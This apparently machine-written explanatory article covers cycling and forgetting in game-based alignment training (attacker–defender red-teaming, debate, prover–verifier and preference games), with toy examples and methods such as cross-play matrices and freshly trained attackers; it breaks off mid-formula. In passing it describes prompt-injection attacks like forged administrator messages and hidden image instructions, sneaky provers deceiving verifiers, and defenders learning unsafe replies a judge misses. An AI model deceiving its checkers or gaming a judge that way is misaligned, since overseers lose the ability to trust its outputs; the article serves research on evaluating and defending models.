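# Cycling risks in alignment schemes structured as games between models

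## Alignment schemes built as games, and three ways they can fail

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. Several alignment methods for language models are structured as games in which models compete and the results determine how training changes them. An attacker tries to trick a defender into unsafe behaviour, two debaters argue before a judge, a prover tries to convince a verifier, or a model competes with rivals to write the answer that people prefer. Companies already use such training on commercial systems. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI built an attacker, also called GPT-Red, with roughly as much computing power as it uses for the reinforcement learning of its recent production models, and used its attacks to train GPT-5.6.

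The approach comes from board games and video games. Self-play, in which a program trains against itself or against another program that is learning at the same time, produced superhuman players of chess and Go. But Samvelyan (2024) notes in the doctoral thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* that self-play can lead to cycles, in which a learner may forget how to play well against earlier versions of itself. Language models that train against each other could have the same problem.

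### From a fixed set of prompts to a learning opponent

A language model begins as a program that continues text. Developers first train it on examples of requests and good replies, then often improve it by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and a judge scores them. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal weights to make the words in high-scoring answers more probable, and the process repeats with new prompts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes this process step by step. The judge can be a person, but human time is expensive, so developers commonly use a classifier, a language model with written instructions, or a "reward model" trained on people's comparisons of answers. Researchers call the model under training a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer to each prompt.

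The weak point in safety training is the supply of prompts. Developers can collect attacks that have fooled earlier models and reward the new model for resisting them. But such collections are limited in size, and Wallace and colleagues observe that models quickly overfit to the attack patterns in them while staying vulnerable to an adversary who adapts. Refreshing the collection helps only for a while. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe the usual routine, in which attackers look for vulnerabilities in a frozen model, developers patch them, and the defender remains a step behind.

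An opponent that learns can supply new attacks aimed at the model in its current state, but it also makes scores harder to interpret. With fixed prompts and a fixed judge, a rising score means the model is getting better at those prompts. When the opponent is learning too, the score depends on both players, so a defender whose results stay flat may be improving, standing still, or cycling through the same strategies.

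### The four games

In the attacker–defender game, the attacker writes a prompt, or plants text in a web page, email or file that the defender will read while doing a task. The defender responds, and a judge decides whether the response is unsafe. The attacker is rewarded for causing a failure, and the defender for staying safe while still being useful. Without the usefulness requirement, a defender could avoid ever losing by refusing every request. Liu and colleagues therefore give the attacker both harmful and harmless requests to disguise, and penalise the defender for refusing the harmless ones. One model plays both roles in their system, whereas *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) uses two separately trained models. The defender is normally the product, but the attacker can also be useful for testing other models or, in the case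 of GPT-Red, producing their training prompts.

Debate is a proposal for questions that are too hard for a person to judge directly. In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two agents see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. A human judge then picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The scheme rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so a debater rewarded only for winning should end up telling the truth. In use, the debating model can give its answer without a debate.

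A prover–verifier game is meant to produce answers that a weaker system can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues had a larger model, the prover, write solutions to school mathematics problems with known answers, while a smaller model, the verifier, estimated whether each solution was correct. The prover has two roles. The helpful prover is rewarded for solutions that are correct and convincing, and the sneaky prover for solutions that are wrong and convincing. The verifier is rewarded for telling correct solutions from wrong ones. The helpful prover is the main product, although the verifier and the sneaky prover are useful too. In a variant from Kim and Lee's *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), the main product is instead a "translator", which rewrites the solutions of a separate, fixed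 solver into a form that the verifier can check. Prover–verifier games resemble debate, but *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes debate, which aims at true conclusions, from prover–verifier games, which aim at legible reasoning.

In a preference game, two policies answer the same prompt, and each is trained to give the answer people prefer. An ordinary reward model gives every answer a single score, so if A scores above B and B above C, A must score above C. But pooled human preferences can be non-transitive, meaning that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) therefore replaces the score with a preference model, which takes two answers and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person would prefer one to the other. Each policy's payoff is the estimated probability that its answer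 is preferred. The policy trains against a blend of itself and its starting point, or against a running average of its past versions, and developers keep the final policy.

### Payoffs, equilibria and distance

Suppose an attacker in a toy game has two tricks, a forged message from an administrator and an instruction hidden in an image. The defender has time to check for only one in each conversation, and it fails if the attacker uses the other. The attacker scores 1 for a success and −1 for a failure, and the defender scores the opposite.

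The two payoffs always add up to zero, so this is a zero-sum game. A preference game is constant-sum, since the two probabilities add up to one, and the same theory covers it. In a general-sum game, the players' interests only partly conflict, and both can do badly at once. Paulus and colleagues argue that safety training is naturally general-sum. If an attack makes the defender produce gibberish, the defender has failed, but a zero-sum rule would give the attacker full reward even though the attack exposed nothing dangerous.

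A best response is the strategy that scores highest against one fixed opponent. If the defender always checks for forged messages, the attacker's best response is always to use images. The defender's best response is then to check images, the attacker goes back to forgeries, and the cycle repeats. The players can settle only if both choose between their two options at random with equal probability. That pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player gains by changing its own strategy alone. The attack success rate, which is the share of attacks in which the defender fails, is then 50%. A two-player zero-sum game may have several Nash equilibria, but all of them give the same expected payoff, which theorists call the value of the game. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) relies on this standard result.

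If the defender instead checks for forged messages 80% of the time, an attacker that picks its tricks evenly still succeeds 50% of the time, so the defender looks as sound as before. But an attacker that always uses images succeeds 80% of the time. The gap of 30 percentage points is the defender's exploitability, meaning how much the best possible opponent gains compared with play at equilibrium. Work on preference games often uses a related measure, the duality gap, which *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) describes as never negative and zero only at equilibrium. Nobody can compute the best possible opponent for real language models, so researchers can only train a strong one, whose gain is a lower bound on exploitability.

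In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits to a strategy first and the other responds. A defender that had to announce its checking habits in advance would do best to announce the even mix, and it would lose nothing by going first in this zero-sum game. In general-sum games, the order of play can change the outcome. Kirchner and colleagues treat the verifier as committing first and the prover as responding. Releasing a model to the public resembles this arrangement, since the developers publish a fixed defender and attackers then have time to study it.

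The case for all four schemes relies heavily on these concepts. Liu and colleagues prove that a defender at Nash equilibrium responds to any prompt with something the reward model rates as safe, assuming a plain refusal scores zero. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) counts a debate protocol as successful if every equilibrium leads to correct answers on almost all questions. Kirchner and colleagues link perfect checkability to a Stackelberg equilibrium, and the Nash equilibrium of Munos and colleagues is a policy that no rival beats more than half the time. These results describe equilibria but don't show that training reaches them. Munos and colleagues prove convergence for a simplified case in which the policy is a table of probabilities. For neural networks, Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee of finding the equilibrium efficiently.

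Most of these methods also restrain how far training can move a model. The usual yardstick is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The divergence of P from Q is the average, weighted by the probabilities in P, of the logarithm of each option's probability in P divided by its probability in Q. If the toy defender began with an even mix and now checks for forgeries 80% of the time, its divergence from its starting point is about 0.19 in natural logarithms. If it now checks only for forgeries, the divergence is 0.69. Identical distributions give zero. The measure is not a true distance, because swapping P and Q changes the result (in the 80% example, from 0.19 to 0.22). For a language model, the options are possible answers or next words.

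KL anchoring subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward, which penalizes a model for drifting away from a reference model, typically a copy of itself from before reinforcement learning. Lambert reports that most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback use such a penalty as of 2026. It is normally used to stop a model from exploiting the judge's mistakes until its output becomes nonsense. Whether it also stabilizes a game between two learners is a separate question.

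### Cycling, forgetting and narrow weakness

Discussions of self-play often treat several failures as one. Samvelyan's account of cycles includes forgetting. Irving and colleagues worry about unstable training in which debaters learn to be honest, forget how to defend against dishonesty, and then lose to dishonest play when it reappears. In their example, forgetting causes the return to old behaviour. But cycling, forgetting and narrow weakness can each occur alone, as three invented cases show.

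Cycling is training that returns to earlier strategies instead of improving against all opponents. In a preference game with three styles of answer, for example, the judge might prefer detailed answers to brief ones, warm answers to detailed ones, and brief answers to warm ones. A policy that trains only against its latest version would then move from brief to detailed to warm and back to brief. Only its choice of style changes; it can still write in all three as well as before, and a one-line instruction would bring any of them back. From the results alone, this could look like forgetting, because the warm policy loses to the brief one that its detailed predecessor had beaten.

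Forgetting is the loss of an ability to handle an opponent or attack that the model once handled. Suppose a defender learns to reject forged administrator messages, so the attacker abandons them for good and turns to images, then to poisoned files. Thousands of updates later, the defender handles images and files well, but those updates have overwritten its ability to reject forgeries, and an old forged message works again. Neither player has returned to an earlier strategy, and the defender's current mix of strengths is new.

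A narrow weakness is a flaw that few opponents find but that an opponent trained to find it can exploit reliably. For example, a verifier might always accept solutions containing one odd mistake with percentages, which no prover happens to make during training. The verifier improves in every round against both new and old provers, so there is no cycling or forgetting. But if someone then freezes the verifier and trains a new sneaky prover against it alone, that prover might win nine times out of ten. Samvelyan reports a similar problem in a football video game, where a search through altered match situations exposed serious tactical failings in TiZero, a system its developers had described as mastering the game.

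The differences matter because the remedies differ. Replaying old attacks during training can prevent forgetting, but it cannot reveal a flaw that no attacker has yet found. A new attacker may find the flaw, but its success does not show whether the defender lost a skill or never had it.

There is also reason to doubt that language models simply repeat the history of game-playing programs. The toy defender cycles because it can check for only one trick at a time, whereas a large model may be able to learn both checks and keep them. But a preference game can have a cycle built into its payoffs, and extra capacity would not remove it. Each scheme therefore has to be examined separately to see which of the three failures it has and why.

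## Why learning against a learning opponent can cycle

The toy game with forged messages and hidden images is small enough to train by hand. A few updates show where a cycle comes from and why more training doesn't end it.

### Two attacks and one check

The table sets out the defender's payoffs. The attacker's are the opposite.

| Defender's choice | Attacker forges a message | Attacker uses an image |
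|---|---|---|
| Check for forgeries | +1 | −1 |
| Check images | −1 | +1 |

This game is called Matching Pennies. Let p be the probability that the defender checks for forgeries, and q the probability that the attacker sends one. On average, checking for forgeries earns the defender 2q − 1 and checking images earns 1 − 2q. For the attacker, a forgery earns 1 − 2p and an image earns 2p − 1. At the equilibrium, where p and q are both one half, every option earns zero.

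Suppose both players learn by multiplicative weights, a standard rule for learning in games. After each round, a player updates the probability x(a) of each option a:

new x(a) = x(a) · e^(η·v(a)) / Σ x(b) · e^(η·v(b))

Here v(a) is the payoff of option a against the opponent's current mix, η is a step size, and the sum runs over all the player's options so that the new probabilities add up to one. Reinforcement learning of a language model is messier, but it also makes high-scoring choices more probable.

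In this example, the defender starts at p = 0.8 and the attacker at q = 0.5, with η = 0.5. Because the attacker uses both tricks equally often, both of the defender's options earn zero and p stays at 0.8. The attacker's forgeries earn −0.6 and its images +0.6. Their weights become 0.5·e^(−0.3) = 0.370 and 0.5·e^(0.3) = 0.675, so q falls to 0.370/1.045, or 0.354. In the second update, checking for forgeries earns the defender −0.29, so p drops to 0.749. The attacker is still responding to p = 0.8, so q falls again, to 0.231. The next table continues the run, and its last column shows the success rate of an attacker that knows the defender's mix and always uses the better trick.

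| Update | Defender checks for forgeries | Attacker sends forgeries | Attack success rate | Best attacker's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 2 | 75% | 23% | 63% | 75% |
| 4 | 47% | 12% | 47% | 53% |
| 6 | 16% | 18% | 29% | 84% |
| 8 | 7% | 50% | 50% | 93% |
| 10 | 10% | 85% | 78% | 90% |
| 12 | 33% | 96% | 65% | 67% |
| 14 | 76% | 97% | 25% | 76% |
| 16 | 95% | 89% | 15% | 95% |
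| 18 | 99% | 56% | 44% | 99% |

The players follow the same cycle as they did with best responses, but gradually. At update 4 the defender passes almost exactly through its equilibrium strategy. It keeps moving because the attacker is using images 88% of the time, so checking images still benefits the defender. By update 18 the pair has completed one cycle, but the defender now checks for forgeries 99% of the time instead of 80%.

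### Circling, spiralling and noise

If the steps shrink until the change is continuous, the players still cycle but no longer spiral. In the two-attack game, p(1 − p)·q(1 − q) then stays at its starting value of 0.04, so the players' mixes follow the same closed loop forever. Whenever the attacker returns to an even mix, the defender is at exactly 80% or 20%.

Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) proved a general version of this in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*. Their result covers two-player zero-sum games that have an equilibrium in which every option gets some probability. The learners "follow the regularised leader", which means that each adds up what every option would have scored so far, then plays the mix with the highest total after subtracting a penalty for lopsidedness. Multiplicative weights is one example. From almost any starting point, such learners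 return arbitrarily close to where they began, infinitely often.

The proof tracks a set of starting points, each described by the differences between the options' accumulated payoffs. The set's volume never changes, so it can't shrink to a single point, as it would if every run converged to one equilibrium. A conserved quantity, like the product above, keeps the differences bounded. Henri Poincaré proved in 1890 that when motion is bounded and preserves volume, almost every run keeps returning close to where it started.

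Actual training moves in discrete steps, and when both players update simultaneously, they spiral outwards. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, and Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, proved this independently. The KL divergence between the equilibrium and the players' current strategies keeps rising, and their strategies drift towards the boundary, where some options have almost no probability. In the example, the divergence summed over both players rises from 0.22 to 1.48 in 18 updates. Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't stop it. Near the equilibrium, a lap with η = 0.5 takes 14 updates and multiplies the distance by about 4.5, while a lap with η = 0.05 takes 126 updates and multiplies it by about 1.17. Bailey and Piliouras found the same outward movement when the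 players used different or decreasing step sizes.

Having the players update in turn helps somewhat, because their strategies stay within bounds, but they still cycle. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019) showed this in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* for players who follow the slope of their payoff.

Noise makes the problem worse, and language-model training is noisy because it estimates payoffs from a limited sample of conversations. *Multi-agent learning under uncertainty* (Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) adds random shocks to a simple game in which noiseless players circle the equilibrium at a constant distance. With the shocks, the average squared distance grows without limit, and the expected time for the players to get any closer to equilibrium than they started is infinite. In a second game, each player loses payoff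 as it moves away from a fixed point, and the noisy players hover near the equilibrium. KL anchoring adds a similar pull toward a fixed point, and a later section reworks the two-attack example with it. For games with a finite list of options, *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* (Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos, 2025) proves that noisy regularised learners can settle only at an equilibrium in which no player randomises. The two-attack game has no such equilibrium, so these learners can't settle in it.

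### The last checkpoint and the average of them all

Suppose a developer ships the defender from update 16. Attacks against it succeeded 15% of the time in training, the lowest rate in the table, but an attacker that sends only images will beat it 95% of the time. The defender from update 4 had a much higher rate in training, 47%, but the best attacker would beat it only 53% of the time. After release, attackers can adapt to a fixed defender, so the best attacker's success rate matters more than the rate in training.

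A good stopping point is also hard to plan. Cheung and Piliouras (2019) proved in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization* that multiplicative weights is chaotic in zero-sum games, meaning that tiny differences in the players' accumulated payoffs grow exponentially. Two nearly identical runs can therefore end up at quite different points of the cycle.

The defender's average policy over the run does much better. If the defender picked a version from updates 0 to 17 at random for each conversation, it would check for forgeries 49% of the time, and the best attacker would succeed 51% of the time. Theorists call this mixture the average iterate, and the final policy the last iterate.

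A player's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single strategy throughout, chosen with hindsight. Cai, Luo and colleagues show in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) that in two-player zero-sum games, the duality gap of the average iterate equals the players' total regret divided by the number of rounds. Multiplicative weights keeps regret per round low against any opponent, so the average gets close to equilibrium even while the players keep cycling.

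But developers normally ship one model. Serving the average iterate would mean keeping every checkpoint and choosing among them at random. Averaging the checkpoints' weights isn't a substitute, because the resulting network need not behave like a mixture of the originals. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026), a theoretical treatment of self-play for language models, acknowledges that its convergence guarantee covers the average iterate, while people evaluate the last one. Cheung and Piliouras give a political example of how averages mislead, in which two competing parties may look moderate on average while swinging between extremes.

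Some learning rules bring the last iterate to equilibrium. Optimistic multiplicative weights counts the most recent payoff twice, which is equivalent to assuming that the opponent will repeat its last strategy. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, proved that its last iterate converges. In the two-attack game, with the same start and step size as before, the defender reaches 52% and the attacker 51% after 18 updates.

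Such guarantees weaken as conditions approach those of language-model training. With Cai and colleagues' method, the last iterate's error shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of rounds, if each player learns what every option would have earned. If a player sees only the payoff of the option it chose, the rate falls to roughly T^(−1/5), so halving the error takes about 32 times as many rounds. The bound also gets worse as the number of options grows. Language-model training scores only the answers the model writes, out of an enormous number of possible ones.

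*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) applies the last-iterate approach to language models. It periodically replaces both the opponent and the reference policy with the current policy, so developers need to store only one extra model.

### When one defence covers both attacks

Now suppose the defender can also learn to check for both tricks at once:

| Defender's choice | Attacker forges a message | Attacker uses an image |
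|---|---|---|
| Check for forgeries | +1 | −1 |
| Check images | −1 | +1 |
| Check both | +1 | +1 |

Suppose the defender starts with a 10% chance of checking both and splits the other 90% between the single checks in the old ratio of 80 to 20. With the same rule and step size, after 10 updates it checks both 87% of the time, and the best attacker succeeds 12% of the time. After 18 updates, it checks both 99% of the time, and the best attacker succeeds less than 1% of the time. The attacker still shifts between its tricks early on, but its choice soon makes almost no difference.

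This fits the other half of the theorem by Mertikopoulos and colleagues. When a zero-sum game has no equilibrium that uses every option, continuous-time learners abandon the options that no equilibrium uses. In every equilibrium of the changed game, the defender checks both, so the single checks die out and the cycle ends.

The combined check can end the cycle even if it reduces the defender's reward. Suppose it subtracts c per conversation, perhaps because a more suspicious model refuses more harmless requests. Checking both then earns 1 − c for certain, while the even mix of single checks earns zero. The combined check is still the equilibrium if c is below 1, but the old cycle returns if c is above 1. Training also has to discover the combined check. Multiplicative weights can't raise a probability that starts at exactly zero, so a defender that never tried checking both would keep cycling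 even when checking both would end the cycle.

### Skill and cycles in the same game

Most games lie between these two tables. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019), Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues proved that any zero-sum game in which both sides have the same options splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part. In a purely transitive game, each player has a rating, and the result of a match is the difference between the two ratings. In a purely cyclic game, every player's wins and losses average to zero over all opponents. Self-play relies on the transitive part, since it assumes that a player that beats the latest version of itself also beats the earlier ones.

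Attackers and defenders have different options, so that theorem doesn't apply to them directly. An earlier paper, *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) by Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, gives a version that does. This version was designed for scoring programs on tasks. It treats each score as the program's average skill minus the task's average difficulty, plus a remainder that the averages don't account for.

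If we split the original two-attack table this way, treating defences as programs and attacks as tasks, the defences have equal skill and the attacks have equal difficulty, so the whole table is remainder. In the changed table, the combined check has a skill of 2/3 and each single check has a skill of −1/3, measured from the overall average. The remainder is the old table for the single checks and zero for the combined check. The changed game therefore still contains the cycle, but training escapes it because the combined check is better on average and is not part of the cycle.

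Cycles also occur among strong programs. Balduzzi and colleagues compared two versions of the Go program AlphaGo and a rival called Zen. The version that used a value network to judge positions won 70% of its games against the version that used a policy network to suggest moves. The policy version beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the value version 60% of the time. Elo, the rating system used in chess, gives each player a single number, so it can't represent this cycle. Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

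A large remainder can occur without a cycle, though. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, all by the same margin. The order is clear, but a rating based on differences would require A's margin over C to be twice as large, and the split counts the shortfall as cyclic. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) proves that Elo fails to recover the transitive part of even some elementary transitive games. Establishing a cycle requires finding players who beat each other in a circle.

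### Spinning tops

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) represents a game as a spinning top to show where cycles occur. The top's height is skill, and its width is the amount of non-transitivity. It is narrow at the bottom, where players lose to everyone, widest around the middle, and narrow again among the best players.

They measured nine games. Eight were small board games: tic-tac-toe, a version of it in which completing a line loses, Connect Four, Hex on a 3×3 board, and Go and Quoridor on both 3×3 and 4×4 boards. For each, they created about 1,000 players from standard search programs by varying the search depth and the random choices, and they included some players that tried to lose. The ninth was the video game StarCraft II, for which they used 900 agents that DeepMind had produced while training its AlphaStar program.

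To measure the width, the researchers computed an equilibrium for the full table of results and set aside the strategies it used as the top cluster. They repeated this with the remaining strategies until none were left. A large cluster means that a player needs many different strategies to avoid exploitation at that level. The clusters were largest at middling skill in all nine games. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) and *JiangJun* (2023) report the same shape in records of human play, the first for online chess and the second for more than 10,000 games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

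If language games had this shape, a skilled enough model could escape most of the cycles, but the evidence that they do is indirect. None of the games studied involves language, and all of them have fixed rules that decide who won, whereas the alignment schemes often rely on a fallible judge. The StarCraft result is also limited because, as Czarnecki and colleagues point out, AlphaStar's agents had trained to beat their predecessors. The shape therefore describes those agents and not necessarily the game.

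One of their theoretical results may carry over more easily. If players can exchange enough information before the outcome is settled, some strategies can use their early moves to identify themselves, then win or lose according to a prearranged list. This makes any pattern of results possible, and in full-size Go it gives a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. The same construction would work in a debate of several turns, provided that the judge could still rule for either side at the end. It would not work with a single attack followed by a single reply, because the attacker learns nothing about the defender before it commits. But these strategies are contrived and mostly weak, so their existence doesn't mean that training would ever reach them.

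Some games don't look like spinning tops. In Blotto, each player divides a fixed number of units among several fields and tries to outnumber the opponent in as many fields as possible. Czarnecki and colleagues found that its clusters kept growing with skill, because better play requires mixing over more and more allocations. A defender that must spread limited attention over many kinds of attack is in a similar position, so greater skill would not end the cycles.

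## How to tell cycling from progress

Developers who train an attacker against a defender usually watch the attack success rate. Suppose it starts at 40%, climbs to 75% when the attacker updates, drops back to 40% when the defender updates, and then repeats this pattern. The same curve could appear whether both players keep improving or keep returning to old strategies.

The curve is ambiguous because both players change over time. Researchers who evolve competing computer programs ran into this problem long ago. Cartlidge and Bullock (*Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, 2004) call plots of success against current opponents "effectively meaningless", because progress, cycling and random drift can all look the same. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator makes fake images and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones, have the same problem. Grnarova, Levy and colleagues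 (*A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*, 2018) attribute it to each network's ability to undo the other's progress.

The attack success rate can fall steadily because the attacker is getting worse, even if the defender isn't improving. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker from a rival training method, MAGIC, on four models that had taken no part in its training. The attacker's average success rate fell from 44% after 150 training steps to 14% after 300. Since the four models hadn't changed, the attacker had become worse.

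### The cross-play matrix

To tell cycling from progress, developers can hold one player fixed while varying the other. They save checkpoints of both models during training, then play every saved attacker against every saved defender, including pairs that never played each other during training. Every pair gets the same tasks, settings and judge. The results form a cross-play matrix, with a row for each attacker, a column for each defender and an attack success rate in each cell. Developers also need a separate count of refused harmless requests to detect a defender that refuses everything.

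Here are two invented examples, with the checkpoints numbered from oldest to newest. In the first, both players make steady progress:

| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 40% | 13% | 3% |
| Attacker 2 | 75% | 40% | 13% |
| Attacker 3 | 93% | 75% | 40% |

In the second, they cycle, and the defender forgets:

| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
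| Attacker 1 | 40% | 13% | 75% |
| Attacker 2 | 75% | 40% | 13% |
| Attacker 3 | 13% | 75% | 40% |

Both runs produce the training curve described above. Attacker 1 meets Defender 1 (40%), Attacker 2 meets Defender 1 (75%), Attacker 2 meets Defender 2 (40%), and so on. The matrices differ only in the two corners where the oldest and newest checkpoints meet, and those matches never occur during training.

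Each row holds the attacker fixed. Under steady progress, Attacker 1 succeeds less and less against newer defenders, but in the cycle its success rate falls to 13% and then jumps to 75%. Each column holds the defender fixed. Against Defender 1, the attackers keep improving under steady progress, but in the cycle Attacker 3 does much worse than Attacker 2. The diagonal, where players of the same age meet, is 40% throughout in both matrices, so it can't distinguish cycling from progress.

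The quickest check for forgetting is the top-right corner of the matrix, where the newest defender meets the oldest attacker. In the cycle, Attacker 1 succeeds 13% of the time against Defender 2 but 75% of the time against Defender 3. The rest of the matrix suggests that further training would probably push both players back toward their first versions, because among the saved models, Attacker 1 does best against Defender 3 and Defender 1 does best against Attacker 3.

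If a later defender model misses a trick that an earlier version caught, it may have lost the skill or merely stopped using it. Developers could find out which by telling it to look for the trick, or by retraining it briefly and seeing how fast the skill returns.

### Patterns in real matrices

The number of cells in the matrix grows with the square of the number of checkpoints. Miconi and Channon's *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures* therefore used only every tenth generation of a 500-generation run, which cut the number of matches by a factor of 100. The simulated creatures competed to get closest to a cube. One creature could beat every opponent in the matrix, including those that had not yet evolved, but it was replaced by a successor that did better against the current opponent. The other population then found a strategy that beat the successor but would have lost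 to the discarded creature.

Cycles can be hard to recognise. In a large matrix, a regular cycle should appear as diagonal stripes, but Cartlidge and Bullock found no regular stripes in 22 published plots. Eight showed progress, four showed none, and ten had an irregular patchwork that they call tartan. Some researchers had taken tartan as evidence of cycling.

To test that reading, Cartlidge and Bullock evolved two populations to play rock–paper–scissors. Players with simple strategies cycled about every 40 generations and produced clear stripes. Players with more complex strategies still cycled, but irregularly, and produced tartan. When players reproduced regardless of their scores, their strategies drifted at random and also produced tartan.

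The players' moves distinguished the irregular cycle from random drift. In the cycle, whenever the best player in one population switched to rock, the best player in the other switched to paper. Under drift, the two populations changed independently. For language models, the equivalent test would be to label attacks by type and check whether old types return after the defender drops the matching defence.

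### What a matrix can miss

A cross-play matrix contains only the attackers that training produced. In one of Miconi and Channon's runs, some creatures beat every opponent from their own run. The corresponding population in another run had no creature with a perfect record, yet it did much better when the researchers tested both populations against opponents from other runs. A language-model defender could be tested the same way, against attackers from a separate training run.

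Differences can also be hard to detect when attack success rates are low. In the published matrix for DACE, an attacker–defender system, success rates on the diagonal range only from 1.56% to 3.44%. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 2% and 3%, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 3,800 attacks per cell. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) reports no successful attacks against some defended models, but the 95% confidence intervals reach 3.8%. Harder tasks, or several attempts at each task, would spread the results out.

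Widely spaced checkpoints can miss a short cycle. In the two-attack run from the previous section, a developer who saved the defender only at updates 0 and 18 would see it favour the forgery check both times and would miss its switch to images in between. Saving a few groups of closely spaced checkpoints would guard against this.

If the judge misses the same share of unsafe replies in every cell, the measured success rates are too low but their pattern doesn't change. It is worse if the defender gradually learns to write the kind of unsafe reply that the judge misses, because the success rates then fall along each row just as they would if the defender were becoming safer. Yu and colleagues re-scored their main safety results with two other judges because the original judge had also supplied the training reward. DACE still outperformed MAGIC.

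### Why a single rating can't represent a cycle

A matrix of 20 attackers and 20 defenders has 400 cells. Elo can summarize it with one rating per checkpoint. It predicts each result from the difference between two ratings, and a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. For the steady-progress matrix, attacker ratings of 1000, 1260 and 1520 and defender ratings of 1070, 1330 and 1590 reproduce all nine cells to the nearest percentage point.

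For the cycle, the best-fitting Elo ratings are equal across the three attackers and equal across the three defenders, so they predict a 43% success rate in every cell. Balduzzi and colleagues make the same point with rock, paper and scissors, which get equal ratings even though the winner between any two of them is certain. More data can't fix this, because ratings always put the players in a single order. If A beats B three times out of four, and B beats C just as often, Elo's formula predicts that C will beat A only one time in ten.

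Leaving out some matches can hide a cycle. Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *Skill Rating for Generative Models*, played 20 saved generators against 20 saved discriminators from one GAN training run. The generators' ratings tracked the quality of their images, even after the researchers dropped matches between checkpoints far apart in training. But in the invented matrices, progress and a cycle differ only in the two corners. Without those corners, the ratings for steady progress would fit both.

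Duplicates can even make a cycle look like progress. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that copies of a weak opponent inflate the ratings of players that beat it. Suppose the developer of the cycling pair saves Attacker 2 twice. The four attackers' average success rates against Defenders 1, 2 and 3 become 51%, 42% and 35%, so Elo ranks the newest defender highest. If training slows down for a while, successive saved models could easily be near-copies of each other.

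Even without a cycle, Elo can rank players in the wrong order. In a type of game that Bertrand and colleagues describe, A might win 55% of its matches against each of B and C, while B wins 95% of its matches against C. Elo then ranks B above A.

Language models may not usually form cycles. *Game Arena* (2026) found none in head-to-head results among eight language models playing Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, and Elo ranked the models in the same order as several other methods. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reports that methods designed to capture cycles barely improve predictions of new votes. But these comparisons involve separately developed models, not checkpoints trained to beat each other.

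### Training a fresh attacker

A stronger test is to freeze the defender and train a new attacker against it alone. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) developed this kind of test for board and card games in *Approximate Exploitability*, using search and reinforcement learning to train the attacker. In small games, the test's estimate converged to the true exploitability. In larger games, the attacker learned to exploit even an agent trained with AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play system for board games.

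Freezing the defender makes the attacker's job easier because the target no longer changes. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), which tests a program that plays Liar's Poker, notes that a small network is enough for the new opponent. For language models, *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) distinguishes this test from one that uses a fixed pool of attacks. It explains that a fixed pool gives every defender the same inputs, whereas an adaptive attacker shows what someone could discover by learning from a particular defender.

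The attacker needs to be scored on tasks it wasn't trained on, because otherwise it may only have memorised what works on a few tasks. In the work on activation consistency training, an attacker is trained from scratch against each defended model on 15 harmful behaviours, then tested on 85 others.

Using several starting points is also safer than using one. Grnarova and colleagues save time by starting from the opponent that the frozen player last faced, but that opponent may be a poor choice. After 300 steps, the MAGIC attacker succeeded less often against the four outside models than the untrained model, which succeeded 33% of the time. An ordinary chat model may refuse to write attacks at all, and in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), the attacker first has to learn to overcome such refusals.

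### Why the result is only a lower bound

Let S(A, D) be the success rate of attacker A against defender D, and let S* be the rate at equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, the defender's exploitability is

E(D) = max S(A, D) − S*

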